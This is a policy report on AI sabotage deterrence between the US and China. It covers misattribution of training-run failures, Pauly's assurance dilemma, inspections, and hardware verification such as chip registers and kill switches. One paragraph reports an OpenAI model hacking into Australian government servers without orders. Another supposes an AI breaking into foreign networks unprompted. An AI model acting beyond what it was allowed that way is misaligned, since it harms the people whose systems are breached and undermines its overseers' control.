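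In 1976, the American admiral Hyman Rickover published a study that found the explosion on the USS Maine was almost certainly internal, most likely caused by a fire in a coal bunker next to the ammunition. Some later researchers still defend the theory that a mine sank the ship. The explosion was not the only cause of the Spanish-American War, since many Americans wanted Spain out of Cuba anyway. But President McKinley did not need to show that Spain was guilty. He told Congress that the loss of the ship proved Spain could not keep an American vessel safe in Havana.

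Iran made the opposite mistake and took sabotage for accidental failure when the computer worm Stuxnet damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at its Natanz plant. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. By most accounts the United States and Israel built it, though neither has officially admitted this. The New York Times journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that Iranian staff had at first blamed bad parts, poor engineering or their own incompetence. These explanations were easy to believe because Iran's centrifuges often broke down anyway.

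The mistake prevented escalation for a while, because Iran had nobody to retaliate against, but it also meant the sabotage could not serve as a warning to stop. Once Iran knew about Stuxnet, it had good reason to suspect sabotage whenever something broke at Natanz. Experience can therefore raise a state's initial suspicion of sabotage as much as a threat can. Chinese and American engineers who investigate failed training runs today also know about Stuxnet, so they may suspect sabotage too.

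### The Chinese ship

A 2026 case that involved neither sabotage nor a training run shows how a false accusation can start inside an intelligence service. According to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), a CNN investigation, a report circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

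CNN's sources said American troops were preparing to board the ship, with military aircraft already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation (summarised in Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). They said an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot had identified it wrongly. The analyst had then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other.

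CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said that the episode "almost started a war", and Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), in The Intercept, repeats that judgement in stronger terms. The claim is hard to assess because, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes, CNN did not say what the ship was carrying or where it was going. China might also have responded to a boarding with no more than a furious protest.

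The same thing could easily happen after a failed training run. An analyst who asked a chatbot whether a rival had caused the failure might get a confident answer based on scraps of intercepted messages, and colleagues who saw only the finished report would not know how weak the evidence was. With the ship, somebody checked in time. It also helped that the accusation was specific, because officials could check the intelligence about the cargo and see that the chatbot was wrong. A claim that someone had secretly degraded a model would be much harder to disprove.

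### Does MAIM need attribution?

Wildeford and Delaney say MAIM falls short of nuclear deterrence partly because attacks are harder to attribute. A country under nuclear attack knows whom to strike back at, but one whose AI project has suffered a cyberattack may not. They expect advanced AI to make this worse by imitating the coding style and working habits of another country's hackers. They also foresee attacks by swarms of AI systems with no clear operator.

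Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection judges MAIM by the wrong standard. Because MAIM is preventive rather than retaliatory, a state that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start it, whoever the saboteur might be.

The reply holds for the decision to start a project, because a state that expects sabotage can be deterred without knowing who would carry it out. But a spiral depends on what the target does after it thinks it has been attacked. If the target blames the wrong state and retaliates, that state experiences an unprovoked attack and may hit back.

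False attribution can also weaken deterrence itself, because accidents happen to obedient states too. In the inequality from the start of this report, a target stops when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of attack if it continues, *q* the chance if it stops, *L* the damage and *G* what it gives up by stopping. Suppose that whenever no attack comes, there is a chance *e* that the target has an accident and takes it for one. If it judges the threatener by the attacks it thinks it has suffered, the gap between *p* and *q* shrinks to

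(*p* − *q*) × (1 − *e*).

With *p* at 0.8, *q* at 0.1, *L* at 100 and *G* at 40, the left side of the inequality was 70 and the target stopped. If *e* is 0.5, the left side falls to 35 and the target continues. The target thinks the threatener has broken its promise, even though the threatener has kept it.

Accidents would help deterrence a little by making the threat seem real, as Hendrycks and Khoja might answer. But in this example they raise the apparent *p* only from 0.8 to 0.9, while raising the apparent *q* from 0.1 to 0.55. A state that had given up an intelligence recursion but still trained ordinary models would have failures every day, and each one it blamed on the threatener would make compliance look more pointless.

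The cause may also be an insider or an AI acting without orders, rather than chance or a government. In 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. An AI might break into a foreign network without being told to. The Straits Times opinion article *US v China* (2026) discusses an OpenAI model that hacked into Australian government servers, and suggests that hostile acts could occur without a political decision. Australia is an American ally and could ask OpenAI what had happened. If the servers had belonged to a Chinese AI laboratory that Washington had already threatened to sabotage, Chinese officials would have had little reason to believe OpenAI's explanation.

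### Records, inquiries and delay

Good records would make accidents easier to recognise. Salpekar and colleagues describe a Meta tool that collects data from every chip every few seconds and identifies which machine has stalled a run. They deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and the tool identified the right machine in 97.8 percent of them. To find silent corruption, Meta also repeats the same training steps under conditions that should always give identical results, and looks for machines whose results differ.

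These tools find the faulty machine but can't show whether somebody tampered with it. The method for silent corruption could still help narrow down the cause. If healthy machines all produce the same wrong result, the fault probably lies in the software or the data, and investigators need records of who changed them and when. Those records have to be kept where an intruder can't alter them. Meta's tool keeps its data only temporarily in the servers' memory, because its purpose is to restart training. But it needs less than a megabyte for each chip, so a snapshot of a 100,000-chip cluster would take less than 100 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

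An investigation may raise suspicion instead of lowering it. Suppose investigators can trace 80 percent of accidents to a particular defective machine, but only 10 percent of sabotage leaves evidence pointing to such a defect. A government that initially thinks sabotage is 25 percent likely will lower its estimate to 4 percent if they find a defective machine, but raise it to 60 percent if they don't. Without the earlier threat, it would have started at 6 percent, and a failure to find a defective machine would have raised its estimate only to 22 percent.

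Better recovery from faults would also help, because a failure that delays training by a few minutes is unlikely to cause an international incident. Meta's new training method divides the chips into groups, so when one chip fails, only its group has to restart. With about 100,000 chips, this raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44 percent to 80 percent.

Spain wanted a *joint inquiry* in 1898, and the two sides might have found it harder to reach opposite conclusions if they had examined the wreck together. Foreign investigators could learn an AI company's secrets and weak points, so the company would be much more reluctant to let them in, especially if they came from the state that had threatened it. It could more easily share a sample of the hostile code or the records of one failed machine, or give them to experts from a third country that both sides trusted.

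A military hotline for AI incidents would be quicker. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, report that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants one. If one country's AI behaved strangely, its government could quickly explain that this was a mistake, that nobody had authorised it, or that investigators did not yet know the cause. The channel that the two governments announced in September might serve the same purpose. A bare denial would prove little, because a guilty government would issue one too. Technical evidence that the other side could check would make the denial more credible.

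Jiang also warns that automated exchanges could happen too fast for any hotline to help. One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and the other side might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposes that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. If the two governments counted large AI datacenters as such infrastructure, the rule would leave time for someone to ask whether a training failure was an accident.

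A government can usually wait before it retaliates for a failed training run. Leaders facing incoming missiles have only minutes to decide, but a ruined model does no further damage while engineers study it. An ongoing attack could do more damage, but the victim can disconnect its systems without striking back. Waiting would be harder during an intelligence recursion. If AI research were going ten times faster than today, a week's pause would set the target back by ten weeks of progress at today's pace. But the target could restart its training before deciding whether to retaliate.

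Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to gather evidence that both sides might accept. After the loss of the *Maine*, the United States waited more than two months but relied on its own inquiry, and it still went to war. China and the United States would need to wait at least several days. Meta sometimes needed that long to find a faulty machine, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University expects Chinese officials to need days or longer to agree on what to say to Washington. Chinese officials refused to answer when American officials called about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023.

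## Can a state threaten a rival's AI project and reassure the rival at once?

A state threatening a rival's AI project usually doesn't know whether the rival is greedy or only insecure, so it needs a policy that would deter a greedy rival and reassure an insecure one. In principle, it could do both by threatening to wreck the project if the rival starts an intelligence recursion and promising to leave it alone otherwise. But much of what makes the threat believable also makes the promise harder to believe.

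### The assurance dilemma

Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. The Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) summarises his article on it. Scholars have mostly explained whether threats work by how credible and severe they are, and have paid less attention to whether the target thinks it can avoid punishment by complying.

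Power alone does not seem to make threats work. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) cites counts in which American threats succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the method, and a wider count in which the stronger state got its way 36 percent of the time. (These rates may be low partly because states threaten their most stubborn rivals.) Pauly's explanation is that a state strong enough to carry out a threat easily can also carry it out after the target has given in.

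A threat to prevent something is easier to combine with a promise than a threat to stop something already under way, because the threatener can keep the promise by continuing to do nothing. *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (Pauly 2025) draws a similar contrast between military force, which a state can withhold, and sanctions, which it has to act to lift. A threat against a recursion that nobody has started is therefore fairly easy to pair with a promise. Covert sabotage that has already begun is much harder to pair with one, because the target's chips would go on failing even if the saboteur had left, so the target couldn't tell that the sabotage had ended.

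Pauly also finds that when the threatener wants several things at once, targets expect punishment whether or not they comply. In the 1990s, Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programs and admitted inspectors, but its leaders came to believe that nothing they did would get sanctions lifted. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Pauly recommends attaching each punishment to a single demand. To follow this advice, Washington would have to keep a sabotage threat separate from its disputes with China over chips, trade and Taiwan.

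A target may also doubt that the other government can keep its promise. During talks on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Obama administration shaped legislation to limit Congress's control over sanctions relief. The Trump administration later abandoned the deal anyway, and Pauly thinks Iran then refused a new bargain because it expected to be cheated again. An American promise about AI would have to bind intelligence agencies and future presidents, and preferably allies too.

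Confessing can also be dangerous, because it may reveal something that makes the threatener angrier. When Britain and the United States persuaded Libya to give up its nuclear program in 2003, they privately showed Libyan officials how much they already knew. A threatener could do the same with an undeclared AI project, but it would also reveal to the target that it knew what to attack.

These cases don't prove that a threat always needs a good promise to work. Pauly acknowledges that Iran cut back its weapons work in 2003 although nobody had tried to reassure it, but he points out that the concession was only partial. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, did demand assurances, but eight years later American and British aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. Officials deciding whether to open a datacenter to inspectors would probably know this, which could make them doubt any assurances they were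 offered.

### Small steps and costly ones

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of spirals that he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites its rival to respond. If the rival does, the state makes a larger concession. Throughout, the state keeps enough force to defend itself, so a greedy rival gains little by exploiting the first concession.

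President Kennedy did something like this in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away, which made the promise easy to check.

AI offers fewer concessions that a rival can check. A threatener could promise to stay out of the networks that run its rival's datacenters, but the rival could never be sure the promise had been kept. The threatener would do better to start with something visible, such as giving notice of its own largest training runs. It could then let experts from a third country visit one of its sites, and later accept a limit on automated research if its rival did too.

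By Kydd's reasoning, the early steps would reveal little about the threatener's motives, since even a greedy state would willingly give notice of training runs. The limit on automated research is the first step that would require such a state to give up much. The small steps are still useful for testing whether the rival responds, but they take time, and a recursion might not leave much.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why even concessions that involve real sacrifice may fail to reassure a rival. A state that expected AI to give it lasting dominance might concede almost anything to be trusted until then. And a sincere government may change its mind, or lose an election, once dominance is within reach. They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it very difficult for the United States to threaten another country's survival even if it wanted to. One idea is hardware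 that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities.

They concede that reassurance would be difficult if a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain such power and meant to use it. But a real rival would probably be unsure of both, so modest reassurance might make war look like the worse option. They also point out that Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss trust between rivals without considering whether a state could deliberately build it.

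### Four ways to combine threats and reassurance

The MAIM proposal combines a threat with inspections and a published escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to lead to inspections, because states won't rush to open their datacenters without a strong reason. But fear of sabotage also gives an innocent state a reason to hide, and the promise attached to the threat is too vague to determine whether the state will hide or allow inspections.

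Mazarr proposes replacing the threat with a formal pledge by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Under this strategy, which he calls *Resilient Equilibrium*, each country also protects its own projects, gathers intelligence on the other's and keeps investing so that it doesn't fall far behind. He admits that the pledge wouldn't solve the problem alone because the two countries trust each other too little, but he sees it as a basis for further measures.

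A greedy state could keep building under this arrangement. Mazarr accepts that because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. If it arrives suddenly instead, the pledge would rule out sabotage when it was most needed.

Frelinger and Mueller ask even less of the rival. Under their *AGI Rideout* strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, aiming to avoid disaster however the race turned out. It would not try to win the race or slow it. An insecure rival would have little reason to fear for its datacenters, though it might worry about the new countermeasures. A greedy rival could build whatever it liked but might gain less by using it.

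In Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways of preventing attacks on AI projects into three approaches. *Protect and preempt* makes an attack unlikely to succeed, by defending the project or weakening the attacker beforehand. *Threaten and respond* deters an attack with the prospect of retaliation. *Reassure and reward* makes peace more attractive, for example through shared technology or greater openness. He expects states to combine them but warns that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". Putting a datacenter under a mountain, for example, protects it from a nervous rival but also leaves that rival unable to stop the work inside.

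| Proposal | Would it restrain a greedy rival? | Would it calm an insecure one? | Could each side check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Yes, if the threatener can find and disable a recursion | Only if the rival trusts a vague promise | Only with inspections that states have yet to accept |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Weakly, by limiting what it could gain | Probably more than the others, if it believes the pledge | Poorly, because sabotage can look like an accident |
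| AGI Rideout | It could build, but might gain less from aggression | Partly, since nobody threatens its project | There is little to check, because the rival promises nothing |
| Mueller's combination | Yes, if defences and retaliation are convincing | Yes, if they don't crowd out the reassurance | It depends on the promises, though good attribution would help |

The choice between MAIM and the other proposals depends largely on how fast superintelligence might arrive. If a recursion could give one state lasting dominance within months, MAIM is the only proposal meant to stop it in time. If progress is slower, the other proposals avoid much of the fear that a sabotage threat would cause.

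MAIM and Mueller's advice also differ on how seriously leaders should take superintelligence. MAIM depends on leaders taking it seriously enough to threaten an attack. Mueller advises a state that is ahead not to oversell the military promise of AGI to a nervous rival, though he doubts the American government could outtalk companies trying to attract investors.

Some measures fit nearly all of these proposals. Mueller thinks that being able to trace an attack to its source is useful under any strategy, and that most defences for AI projects do little to help their owners attack. The target would have to share this view of defences, and Hendrycks and Khoja's suspicion of hardening suggests that it might not.

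### What inspectors learn

Inspection is the obvious way to make a conditional threat work, because it lets a state show that it has complied. But inspectors also learn how to damage the project. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. A month earlier, American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included those services.

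A calculation with invented numbers shows when an honest state would be safer with inspections. Let *g* be the chance that the threatener intends to attack whatever the inspectors find. If it doesn't, it attacks only when it wrongly concludes that the target is cheating, which happens 20 percent of the time without inspections and 5 percent with them. An attack disables the project 40 percent of the time without inspections, and 80 percent of the time if inspectors have revealed its weak points. The chance of losing the project is then

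- without inspections: (*g* + 0.2 × (1 − *g*)) × 0.4
- with inspections: (*g* + 0.05 × (1 − *g*)) × 0.8

Inspections cut the risk from 8 percent to 4 if *g* is zero, but raise it from 14 percent to 19 if *g* is 20 percent. With these numbers, an honest state should admit inspectors only if it puts *g*, the probability that the threatener is looking for a chance to attack, below about 9 percent. A state that had just received a sabotage threat might well put *g* higher.

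An inspection method that revealed less would change this a lot. If inspections raised an attack's chance of success only to 50 percent, an honest state would be safer with them as long as *g* was below about 35 percent.

### Checking a project without exposing it

A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation from outside the container. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this case to show that AI lacks a physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept as proof.

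In-person inspection is the most practical method for now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that states could already inspect datacenters this way, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest checks, which would combine surprise visits, tests of hardware samples and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers a video tour in which a remote auditor tells the staff where to point the camera, and rates this as relatively invasive too. The paper is about finding smuggled chips, but suggests that governments could use export controls to try out methods for later AI agreements.

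Some newer methods keep inspectors further from the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole cluster at the connection between the datacenter and the outside world, instead of checking each chip. A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from data. An inspector can use it to confirm later that nobody has altered a record, without having seen the contents at the time. Under this proposal, the two sides wouldn't need a processor that both trusted, which matters because Chinese regulators already suspect American chips of having back doors. But a record of traffic wouldn't by itself show whether people or AI systems had designed the experiments run inside the cluster.

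A ban on recursion raises this question, and such a ban needs checks on research as well as on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some for finding secret projects and others for monitoring organisations that have declared risky work. It ranks them by an informal judgment of their benefits and drawbacks, including lost privacy. These mechanisms could form part of an inspection system, but nobody has built one yet.

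Several popular proposals would give an attacker what it wanted. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight plans for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of where AI chips are, and four include kill switches that could turn the chips off. An honest state might accept both from an inspectorate it trusted. It would have reason to refuse if it thought the threatener could get access to them, since the threatener could then use the register to find targets and the switches to shut down the state's chips.

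| Method | What it could show about compliance | What an attacker might learn or gain |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in person | What equipment a site has and how staff use it | Its layout, power supply and cooling |
| Guided video tour | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Much of the same, but only what the camera shows |
| Register of chip locations | Whether chips have gone missing | Where to aim |
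| Fingerprints of network traffic | Whether records of the traffic are genuine | Probably little |
| Kill switches | Little, though they could enforce a limit | A way to disable the chips |

The locations of the largest datacenters are fairly well known. The more valuable secrets are which building holds the most advanced project and where its owners keep spare copies of the model. An agreement could let inspectors count chips at the big sites without asking where the copies are. A state that complied would know it could recover from an attack, which might make it more willing to let inspectors in.

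Undeclared sites are the main weakness of any such system. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors, cameras and other monitoring could control known sites, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. But the research group Epoch AI, working mostly from public sources, has located datacenters that hold only about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and governments with spies could find more. A threatening state that feared it had missed some sites might still attack a rival that had passed every inspection.

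### Must the threatener accept the same limits?

A promise not to sabotage a state that complies leaves much of what that state fears unaddressed. It may stop its own recursion and avoid attack, but the state that threatened it may then build superintelligence instead.

Suppose the target thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the threatener will sabotage it after it stops, and a 50 percent chance that the threatener will run a recursion of its own. Its chance of escaping both is

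0.9 × 0.5 = 45 percent.

In the small model described earlier, a security-seeking state that expects sabotage to succeed 80 percent of the time will stop its AI project only if it sees at least a 68 percent chance of being left alone afterward. A perfect promise not to sabotage would raise that chance only from 45 to 50 percent. If the threatener instead accepted a limit that cut the chance of its own recursion to 5 percent, the target's chance of being left alone would rise to about 86 percent, and it would stop.

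A defender of MAIM can answer that the target doesn't need to trust the threatener's restraint, because the target can threaten sabotage too. That works only if both sides can see and disable each other's projects. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China, since the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several private companies. Mutual threats would also give each side two reasons to worry about intruders in its networks.

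States sometimes accept unequal limits. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries may keep nuclear weapons, while nearly all others have agreed not to have them. But many of those others had a powerful ally to protect them, and most gained more from their neighbours' restraint than they lost by their own. China has no such protector against the United States, so it would probably want limits that applied to both countries.

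Equal limits would require the United States to give up more if its companies were closer to a recursion, so accepting them would be a convincing signal. But if both countries gave up recursions today, the United States would keep whatever lead it had, and Chinese leaders might object to that as much as to the threat.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two promises that a state could build into its AI hardware. It could guarantee that its AI development won't significantly change the balance of power, or only that it won't threaten other states' sovereignty, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The second promise would let the United States stay ahead while protecting China's most vital interests. But it would probably be harder to verify, because inspectors can count chips but would struggle to show that an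 AI could not help to find a missile submarine.
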